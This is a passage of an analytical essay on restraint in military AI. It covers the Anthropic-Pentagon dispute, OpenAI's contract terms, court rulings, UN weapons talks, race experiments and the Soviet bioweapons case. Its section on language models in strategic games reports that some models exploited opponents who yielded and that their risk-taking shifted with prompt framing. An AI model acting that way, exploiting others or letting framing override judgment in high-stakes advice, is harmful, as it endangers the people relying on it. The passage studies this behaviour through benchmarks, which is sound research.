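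OpenAI had loosened its limits first. It explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). When OpenAI deleted the phrase that January, it said that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. The Pentagon did not sign its large contracts for language models until 2025, so OpenAI was probably responding to business it hoped to win rather than business it was losing. In the simple model, this means the cost of restraint rose while rivals' restraint stayed about the same.

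According to OpenAI employees cited by TechRadar, the Pentagon used OpenAI's models during the company's ban on military use through Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology and did not apply the same policy. A company's limit can therefore fail even without a rival if a partner is free to sell the same technology to the military.

### What Anthropic refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a harder test, because the buyer demanded that the company drop its limits and then punished it for refusing.

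In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued for the paperwork and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and the contracts anticipated refining models in areas that included "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the red lines Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. But "autonomous systems" seems too broad a phrase to settle the matter, since it could mean supply vehicles or weapons that pick their own targets.

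The dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to extend the arrangement to its classified networks. In its January 2026 AI strategy, as quoted by longform.social, the Pentagon called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic would not sign without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive made the refusal public in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". It had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to force the removal of the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei noted that the last two threats contradict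 each other, because one implies that Claude is a danger and the other that it is essential.

Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Better models could remove the first objection but not the second. Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Amodei began the statement by supporting the use of AI to defend democracies, and listed intelligence analysis and simulation among the department's existing uses of Claude.

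The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise an operation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the possibility of a model shutting down unexpectedly in the middle of one. The Pentagon's position also has a democratic argument in its favor, which some critics of military AI share. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute suspects that the military wants models with few safeguards, but she also worries about corporations making decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", as she put it in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

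The same administration that signed the July 2025 contract with Anthropic blacklisted the company eight months later, so a change of government alone cannot explain the dispute. In between, the Pentagon's purchasing policy changed, as did the sensitivity of the work it wanted AI to do.

### Who took the work, and on what terms

Other suppliers quickly displaced Anthropic. On 27 February, hours after publicly backing the company, Altman announced that OpenAI had made its own deal (Fortune, 2026). In May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had bought xAI) and the start-up Reflection, according to DW. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* also lists Oracle. In the earlier example with three developers, one willing outsider was enough to make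 a pact between the other two pointless. The Pentagon had eight willing suppliers, though not all of them build leading models of their own.

OpenAI said it had kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the contract, so readers can compare its terms with the announced limits.

| OpenAI's announced limit | Wording it published | What the wording leaves open |
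|---|---|---|
| **No mass domestic surveillance** | No intentional use for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" | Unintended collection, and surveillance of everyone else |
| **No directing of autonomous weapons** | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| **No high-stakes automated decisions** | No decisions that need a human decision-maker's approval under the same authorities | Decisions that no rule reserves for a human |

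The same contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The limits in the second and third rows go no further than existing rules, some of which the department writes itself. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so loosening them later would not change the contract's limits. The extracts give the date of one directive on autonomous weapons, but they contain no general clause that ties the contract to the current versions of the other laws and policies.

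OpenAI puts more weight on its technical controls. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety software around them, and its own cleared staff take part. OpenAI can also end the contract if the government breaks the terms. These controls come closer to a veto than any clause in the table, because the company could notice a forbidden use and stop it. But OpenAI also earns revenue from the contract, and the White House has since told agencies to rule out supplier vetoes of this kind.

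A fully autonomous weapon with a dependable data link could use a model running in the cloud, although OpenAI argues that this is impossible because such a weapon needs the model on board. OpenAI's reasoning does hold for a drone whose communications an enemy is jamming. Fully autonomous weapons also do not need a chatbot company's product. The Intercept cites a *New York Times* report of August 2026 on fully autonomous drones guided by software running on Nvidia chips.

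OpenAI imitated Anthropic's limits in its announcements while replacing Anthropic on the classified networks. It is less clear why the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic, and OpenAI wrote that it did not know. OpenAI's wording mostly restated the law, so the department may have given up nothing by accepting it. The Pentagon may also have objected less to technical safeguards than to a contractual right to refuse uses. Or the dispute with Anthropic may have become personal and political, which is roughly what one of the courts later found.

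Public criticism did change the deal's wording. Researchers and policy experts attacked the deal, and OpenAI withheld the full contract when The Intercept (2026) asked for specific language. Within days Altman announced stricter terms, which mentioned commercially purchased personal data for the first time and excluded the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, unless they sign a new agreement. This looks like an effect of the reputational reward in the simple model. The concession may also have been easy to make, because by OpenAI's account the department had said all along that it did not intend to use the tools for domestic surveillance.

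Much less is public about the other suppliers' terms. The Pentagon's announcement mentioned "lawful operational use", and The Decoder presumes the rest accepted the same conditions as OpenAI. One contractor said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. OpenAI's amended contract has a "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept has received Google and xAI documents that contain no such section, but it is still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

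Google signed even though hundreds of its employees, including many from its AI laboratory DeepMind, had sent a letter days before the announcement urging its chief executive not to deepen the company's military work, according to Daily AI Bites. In 2018 a staff protest had made Google withdraw from a military contract. That protest was larger, with thousands of signatures, but Google also had less to lose then, because the contract was a single deal in a side business. Refusing in 2026 would have meant leaving a market that all its main competitors except Anthropic had just entered, and turning down a government that had shown it would punish companies that refused.

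### The disputed request for fewer refusals

The contract documents also show how hard it is for outsiders to know what a company has agreed to. A revised version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, labelled P00003, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning that they rarely decline a user's request. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version, also labelled P00003.

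An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the document was probably an early draft from the department, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that it is not in the signed agreement. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. A few days afterwards, the lawyer said that the document was not final and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The version signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government has redacted all of the section's text.

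The Pentagon probably wanted the clause, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the department. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever signed it. The company's denial is specific, and a large bureaucracy could plausibly have mixed up versions, but neither party has released the only document that could settle the matter. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to be cautious about its framing, though not about the documents.

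Adverse selection requires this kind of hidden information. Customers and recruits cannot read the contracts, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI's safeguards are stricter than Anthropic's were, as OpenAI claims, or looser, as its critics suspect. Even the government's lawyer seems to have been confused about which version was in force.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its $200 million contract and its place on the classified networks. It says the designation has also cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock-market listing. In March, however, Amodei (2026) had told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected, because the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. A company has reason to play down such damage when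 addressing customers and to stress it in court. Both statements could still be true, since Hegseth had also ordered military contractors not to do any business with Anthropic.

Taken at face value, the claimed loss is at least ten times the maximum value of the contract. In the stag hunt between two developers, a penalty worth a third of the contract was enough to make both prefer dropping their limits together, yet Anthropic kept its limits under a far larger one. Perhaps its leaders care about the two uses more than the model allows for. They may also have expected the courts to lift the penalty, or feared that they would lose more among staff and civilian customers by giving in than the Pentagon could take away. We can't tell these motives apart from this episode, but a model that counted only contracts and fines would have predicted that Anthropic would give in.

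Anthropic did not regain the military work, but it gained credibility by accepting losses for its limits that an insincere company would have been unlikely to accept. It also won some support from rivals. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation and asked that every laboratory be offered the terms OpenAI had obtained.

The refusal did not keep Claude out of the war either. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March, according to The Intercept, that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran despite Hegseth's ban, including for "target identification". Anthropic's two limits would not have forbidden this if people made the final decisions. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A developer that cannot tell whether the military used its model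 in a particular strike will also have trouble telling whether the military broke one of its limits.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so two courts reviewed the decision. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations. She called it "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon may still stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

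On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused the two uses, and rejected the company's retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Judge Henderson dissented, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

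The full court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing. Anthropic entered December with one designation struck down and the other in force.

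The two rulings correspond to different games. Under Judge Lin's ruling, a company that keeps its limits loses only the customer, which is ordinary selection by the buyer. Under the appeals court's ruling, it may also face a penalty set by the customer. Other developers deciding whether to adopt limits like Anthropic's will want to know which game they are in. Neither ruling makes the Pentagon buy a restricted model, so a court victory would reduce what a company loses by keeping its limits, but competitors could still displace it.

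### Calls to slow down, and a lawsuit

By September 2026 several company leaders had also called for slower development. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

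The suit threatens the expectation that, in theory, makes pacing possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that would pace if its rival did needs some reason to expect that the rival will. Talking is the easiest way to create that expectation, and the plaintiffs treat the talk as evidence of a cartel. Even if the plaintiffs lose, lawyers will advise executives to say less to each other.

Calls for a slower race are weak evidence of restraint. A leader gives up almost nothing by supporting one while every company keeps racing, and a firm that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the others. The statements are about as consistent with public relations as with a stag hunt, in which each company would slow down if it trusted the rest to do the same.

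### Declarations that bind nobody

Governments' commitments on military AI have mostly been voluntary. In February 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised in The Hague. States that endorse the declaration agree to review new systems for legality, test them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Further REAIM summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026.

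The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, covers AI in general. Its signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026).

| Initiative | Who joined | Who stayed out | What is enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US political declaration, 2023** | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | China, Russia | Nothing |
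| **REAIM, The Hague, 2023** | About 60 states, including the US and China | Israel; the hosts did not invite Russia | Nothing |
| **REAIM, Seoul, 2024** | About 60 states, including the US | China | Nothing |
| **REAIM, A Coruña, 2026** | 35 of the 85 states attending | The US, China | Nothing |
| **Paris Call, 2026** | Six states, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | The US, China, Google, Meta | Nothing; it sets no deadlines or common risk limits |

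In A Coruña, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves if their adversaries didn't. This describes the problem with a binding treaty well, but it is a poor explanation for refusing to sign a text without obligations, because a state in a prisoner's dilemma could sign and then do as it liked. Governments that refuse must think that signing even a non-binding text has drawbacks. They may expect their own courts, voters or allies to cite it against them, or see it as the first step towards a binding one.

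The timing of the American reversal also suggests that competition with China was not the cause. The United States signed at Seoul in 2024 even though China declined, which would have been the natural time to leave if it had been matching China's restraint. It first stayed out in 2026, at A Coruña, under a president who had already kept it out of a declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A change of government explains this better than a best response to China does, although the A Coruña text may also have been more demanding than the earlier ones.

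In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise fits the theory of shared danger more closely. But it may have changed nothing, since neither government is known to have planned to give AI that control, and no inspector verifies compliance.

### The consensus rule in the UN talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under it for more than ten years, and these talks are the only ones that might lead to binding rules. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

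In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus and without prejudging its nature (CCW, 2025). The UN Secretary-General wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. By March of that year the group's chair already expected to miss that date, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that he had trouble securing consensus even on non-binding elements. The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Supporters of a treaty complained that the United States and Russia had weakened it.

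Support for doing more looked broad. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries, none of them a great power (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama), pressed for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 governments that backed such an instrument or were open to negotiating one. The drop from 163 to 98 suggests how much support is lost when countries are asked to accept a legal obligation instead of a general resolution, though the figures come from different forums and the second is a campaign's own count.

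The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks how the proposed mandate changed.

| Stage | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| **Early in the week** | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| **Friday afternoon** | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
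| **Saturday, about 2:00** | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| **Saturday, by 3:30** | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The expert group will now spend 2027 and 2028 drafting, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether the result should be binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, says this process gives both powers a veto over any later step. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one by letting the experts draft an instrument instead of a set of elements for one.

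The majority made all the concessions because the alternative was no mandate, which Russia could accept. The theory of vetoes predicts this for a forum with no rule yet in place. The consensus rule explains why the talks stalled, but not why Russia and the United States objected. Russia contends that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. The United States said it preferred voluntary norms, though it had declined to sign a set of them in A Coruña nine months earlier. Both may expect to benefit from the weapons. If so, a majority vote would have led to negotiations on a treaty that neither would have joined.

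Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one outside the CCW, so that no opponent could block it. It would bind only the states that joined, and they might leave if they felt threatened by neighbours that had not. Several European states have recently withdrawn from the ban on landmines because they feel threatened by Russia, which never joined it.

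## What the models can and cannot show about real arms races

Companies and governments usually had several reasons for dropping limits on military AI, so their record rarely shows which model is right. Economists have the same problem with markets, and some have tried to explain what a simple model can show when nobody can test it cleanly.

### Which assumptions matter

Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, takes Akerlof's used-car market as a test case. Akerlof offered no evidence that owners of nearly new cars know more about them than buyers do, and his result, that nobody sells a car, is too extreme for real markets. Sugden thinks economists still learned something from the model because it describes a market that could exist, in which trade collapses only if sellers know more than buyers. If real markets show a milder version of this collapse, readers have some reason to suspect the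 same cause. This is an inductive inference, like expecting Cleveland's housing market to resemble Detroit's, and it can be wrong in the same way.

Sugden's other example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Dimes and pennies are scattered over an 8 by 8 grid with some empty squares. If fewer than a third of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square where at least a third are. The coins usually end up sharply segregated, although the rule never requires a majority of the same kind. Sugden got the same result with other settings, and expects that triangles or hexagons would work as well as squares. The conclusion therefore depends on the mild preference that the one-third rule represents, not on the shape of the grid.

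In the variant of Sahoo and colleagues' model with a penalty for being more restrained than rivals, restraint was still low, but rivals no longer responded to one actor's restraint by relaxing their own. The model therefore gives better support to the claim that competition keeps restraint low than to the claim that restraint invites free riding.

Sugden also asks whether a model's assumptions fit what people know about the world, much as readers expect characters in a realistic novel to behave believably. In the original payoff function, a restrained actor loses nothing to an unrestrained competitor, which is hard to believe of an industry in which Palantir took over Google's contract.

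A model can fit one situation and fail in another. In *Second thoughts on economics rules*, the economist Dani Rodrik explains that the main message of his book is "It's a model, not the model." A minimum wage, for example, reduces employment if employers compete for workers but may increase it if one employer can set wages. The Cato Institute's review of the book uses this example to explain that an assumption is critical if the conclusion no longer holds when the assumption is unrealistic.

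In *What Kind of (Social) Science Is Economics?*, Rodrik (2014) lists four ways to check whether a model applies. The table applies these checks to the question of whether one developer's restraint makes its rivals more or less restrained.

| What to check | Question about military AI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical assumptions** | Does a restrained developer lose work to unrestrained rivals? | Anthropic did in 2026 |
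| **Mechanisms** | Do developers choose their limits by looking at their rivals' limits? | OpenAI announced limits like Anthropic's, but may have given up nothing by doing so |
| **Conclusions** | Do developers loosen their limits when rivals tighten theirs? | Unclear, because elections and better technology coincided with the changes |
| **Incidental implications** | Does a developer tighten its limits when rivals loosen theirs, as the original payoff function implies? | Anthropic kept its limits, but is not known to have tightened them in response |

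Rodrik also separates "what if" questions from "why" questions. The models of restraint answer "what if" questions, such as what would happen if every actor faced the same minimum level of restraint. Explaining why Google dropped its ban in 2025 is harder, because it takes a full list of possible causes and a way to weigh them, and a model of competition supplies only one of those causes.

Models can still make a disagreement more precise. Two people who disagree about whether Anthropic's refusal did any good may find that they agree about the contracts it lost and disagree only about whether other developers will follow its example. They would then know what evidence to look for.

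### Unmeasured payoffs and divided governments

No one has measured the payoffs in any of these models, so the sizes of the effects are unreliable. If each of the three values Sahoo and colleagues assumed could be half or double, equilibrium restraint could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.60, according to a calculation that is not in their paper. A larger competitive advantage still lowers restraint throughout that range, so the direction of the effect is much more reliable than its size, provided the payoff function has the right form.

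Payoffs also cannot determine which equilibrium occurs when a game has several, as in the stag hunt between two developers. The outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do, and those expectations come from history, leadership and conversation, which the payoff table does not include.

The models also treat each state as a single player with fixed aims, but real governments contain ministries that disagree, and elections can change a government's aims. Suppose two governments are in the stag hunt, where restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more than 75% likely to keep its limits. One government has a 30% chance of losing power to a party that would drop the limits. If the choice has to hold beyond the election, the other government can be at most 70% confident, so it drops its own limits first, even though both governments want mutual restraint.

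### How people behave in a race

Experiments can test whether people respond to incentives as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online to play companies competing for "technological supremacy". The 340 people who finished played in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development, then saw what the other had chosen.

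A safe move took a company one step forward and an unsafe move took it 1.5 steps. Against a safe rival, an unsafe move immediately earned 2.4 units and a safe move earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, an unsafe move earned 2 units and a safe move earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize.

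A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of its moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each pair faced only one of these maximums.

In the model that accompanies the experiment, strategies that earn more become more common. The table compares what participants did with the model's predictions, as Pham and colleagues reconstructed them.

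| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves in the model | Unsafe moves by people |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 99% | 64% |
| **60%** | 98% | 56% |
| **90%** | 2% | 56% |

People responded to risk much less than the model's players did. Domingos and Han brought the model closer to the data by making its players behave far more randomly. Even the difference between 64% and 56% is uncertain. They added the 10% version later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two versions. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for nationality and other personal traits.

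The rules may explain part of the weak response to risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. Playing safe throughout earns a tie worth 59 units. By a calculation not in the paper, a single unsafe move wins the race and is worth 99 units on average, even when the maximum risk is 90%. This is because one unsafe move in nine carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A high maximum risk therefore discourages constant unsafe play, but players still have a strong incentive to get slightly ahead.

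A rival's last move mattered more. Suppose a player has just played safe, is about level with the rival, and would have a 50% chance of playing unsafe next if the rival had also played safe. If the rival played unsafe instead, that chance rises to about 65% in the main analysis, which Domingos and Han had not planned before seeing the data. In the regression they had planned, it rises only to about 57%, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. The planned regression may hide some real matching because it lets each pair have its own usual level of unsafe play, and two players who keep copying each other will both end up with a high level.

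This tendency to match an unsafe rival is evidence that restraint levels are strategic complements rather than substitutes. If they were substitutes, as in the payoff function of Sahoo and colleagues, an unsafe rival would have made players more careful. But the prize encourages matching, because a player who falls half a step behind and stays there wins nothing. Matching might be less common in a military market where several suppliers share the work.

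The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of playing unsafe had about a 57% chance when one step behind. This effect was barely significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that excluded players' first moves. Among players who had just played unsafe, the same coefficients imply that those behind were slightly less likely to play unsafe again. The results are consistent with the idea that careful players become less cautious when they fall behind, but not with a general rule that whoever is behind takes more risks.

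The experiment also left out harm to other people, because an unsafe company endangered only its own earnings.

### Language models in the same games

Researchers have also had language models play such games, because models are cheaper to study than people. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the race between two companies. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe move 33% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 54% and people 56%.

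GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but it seems to have reached it differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the influence on the predictions for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. When they grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns, people's sequences fell into all eleven, while most of GPT-5-nano's fell into three cautious ones.

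Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, instead of disliking it, raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, were almost unrelated to how they played. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A sensible-looking move therefore doesn't prove that a model has understood the game.

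In GT-HARMBENCH, Cobben and colleagues tested 15 AI models on 1,535 short scenarios, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each model played both sides. On average, the models chose the action that was best for both sides together in 61% of cases.

| Game | Choices that were best for both sides together |
|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 47% |
| **Stag hunt** | 57% |
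| **Chicken** | 77% |

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus made the cooperative choice 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Wording also affected the results. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken reduced how often models chose the jointly best action by about 11 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time.

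They also gave six models ways to cooperate. A trusted mediator that recommended an action to each side raised the share of jointly best choices by 31 percentage points. But in chicken, where each side wants the other to give way, messages between the players increased mutual disasters from 6% to 26%, and contracts increased them to 38%. Models that learned the other side would give way often pressed ahead themselves. This resembles the free riding in the payoff function of Sahoo and colleagues.

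None of these results measures how governments behave. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios and their payoffs, so the benchmark partly reflects one model's assumptions about how states think. The human players had a few minutes, complete information about each other's moves and a £2 prize, whereas a cabinet deciding on a weapons programme has months, unreliable intelligence and officials who want different things. The language-model results would be more relevant if ministers asked such models for advice, and the models' sensitivity to wording would then itself be a danger.

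### Biological weapons after 1969

The American decision to give up biological weapons is one of the closest historical cases to the models' starting point. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would never use them, would destroy its stocks and would limit research to defence. He cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A six-month government review had concluded that they gave the country no compelling military advantage.

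The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. The Soviet Union signed the resulting Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, when it took effect, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. The convention did not provide for inspections.

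The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention from the start, beginning a massive expansion of its weapons programme just as it signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Federation's *Biopreparat* reports that in 1973 the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a civilian pharmaceutical company that served as a cover for weapons work. The programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. It continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin later confirmed that it had existed.

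None of the papers on restraint applies its model to this case. The table shows what each would have led an observer to expect.

| Model | United States | Soviet Union | Which outcomes fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Arms | Arms | Soviet only |
| **Stag hunt** | Rearms once it suspects cheating | Arms if it distrusts the United States | Soviet only |
| **Original payoff function (substitutes)** | Stays restrained while its rival arms | Arms more when its rival is restrained | Both |
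| **Variant (complements)** | Follows its rival and rearms | Arms if it thinks its rival is arming | Soviet only |
| **Gan's agreement, without monitoring** | Arms | Arms | Soviet only |

Only the original payoff function matches what both countries did. But matching the outcome is just one of Rodrik's four checks, and the evidence about motives supports it less well. In that model, the Soviet Union should have armed because American restraint left it an advantage. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, think instead that Soviet officials increased anthrax production at least partly because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

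That motive fits the variant, in which an actor arms because it thinks its rival is arming. The United States had given up its weapons, but this evidently did not convince Moscow, roughly as Patell and Guest's result about sunk costs would predict. But distrust may explain only the size of the programme, not the decision to have one. In testimony to Congress, also called *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg concluded that an American disinformation effort, which he called counterproductive, did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. Moreover, the Soviet programme began in the 1920s, long before there was any American restraint to exploit.

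It is harder to say what "the Soviet Union" believed. The Politburo and the general staff made the main decisions, and even managers at Biopreparat were not cleared to know about them. Treating the country as one player hides the possibility that the diplomats who negotiated the treaty and the officers who broke it wanted different things.

Four of the five models are wrong about the United States, which held back from biological weapons while the Soviet Union cheated. In the early years, it may have held back because it did not know about the cheating. But it publicly questioned Soviet compliance after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and it still did not restart its own programme.

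A better explanation is that American restraint never depended on Soviet restraint. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and had found little use for biological ones in its review. It also had a reason to discourage other countries from acquiring them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* argues that American planners feared poorer countries would use biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Nixon told those countries that the weapons had little military value, although secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. Restarting the programme would have undermined that message. Nixon also had political reasons to renounce biological weapons, because he was under pressure over the use of toxic herbicides in Vietnam.

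An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose biological weapons were worth 1 to the United States but had drawbacks of 2, counting both the money spent and the encouragement to other countries. Arming would then leave the United States 1 worse off whether or not the Soviet Union cheated. Suppose the weapons were worth 3 to Soviet leaders and also had drawbacks of 2, so that arming left them 1 better off whatever the United States did. In the only equilibrium, the United States refrains and the Soviet Union arms. American weapons would not remove the danger that Soviet weapons posed to Americans.

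The 1969 review of biological weapons found no compelling advantage in them, which seems to have mattered most in the decision to give them up, whereas the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats speed in AI as decisive. The biological weapons case therefore gives little reason to expect a country to give up military AI in general while a rival pursues it. It gives more reason to expect restraint in particular uses that armed forces value little or fear themselves, such as letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons.

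The Soviet side of the case shows the danger of agreements without inspections. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, a country gains by cheating unless the chance of timely detection is at least 32%. The convention had no organised way to detect violations, and a pharmaceutical company was a convenient place to hide them. A civilian data centre could hide military AI work in the same way.

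### Whether "arms race" is the right description

Some researchers object to calling this competition an arms race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argue that a race might lead competitors to neglect safety. They also argue that talking about a race can do harm even if none exists, because it encourages governments to see AI as a contest that someone must win and makes cooperation look naive.

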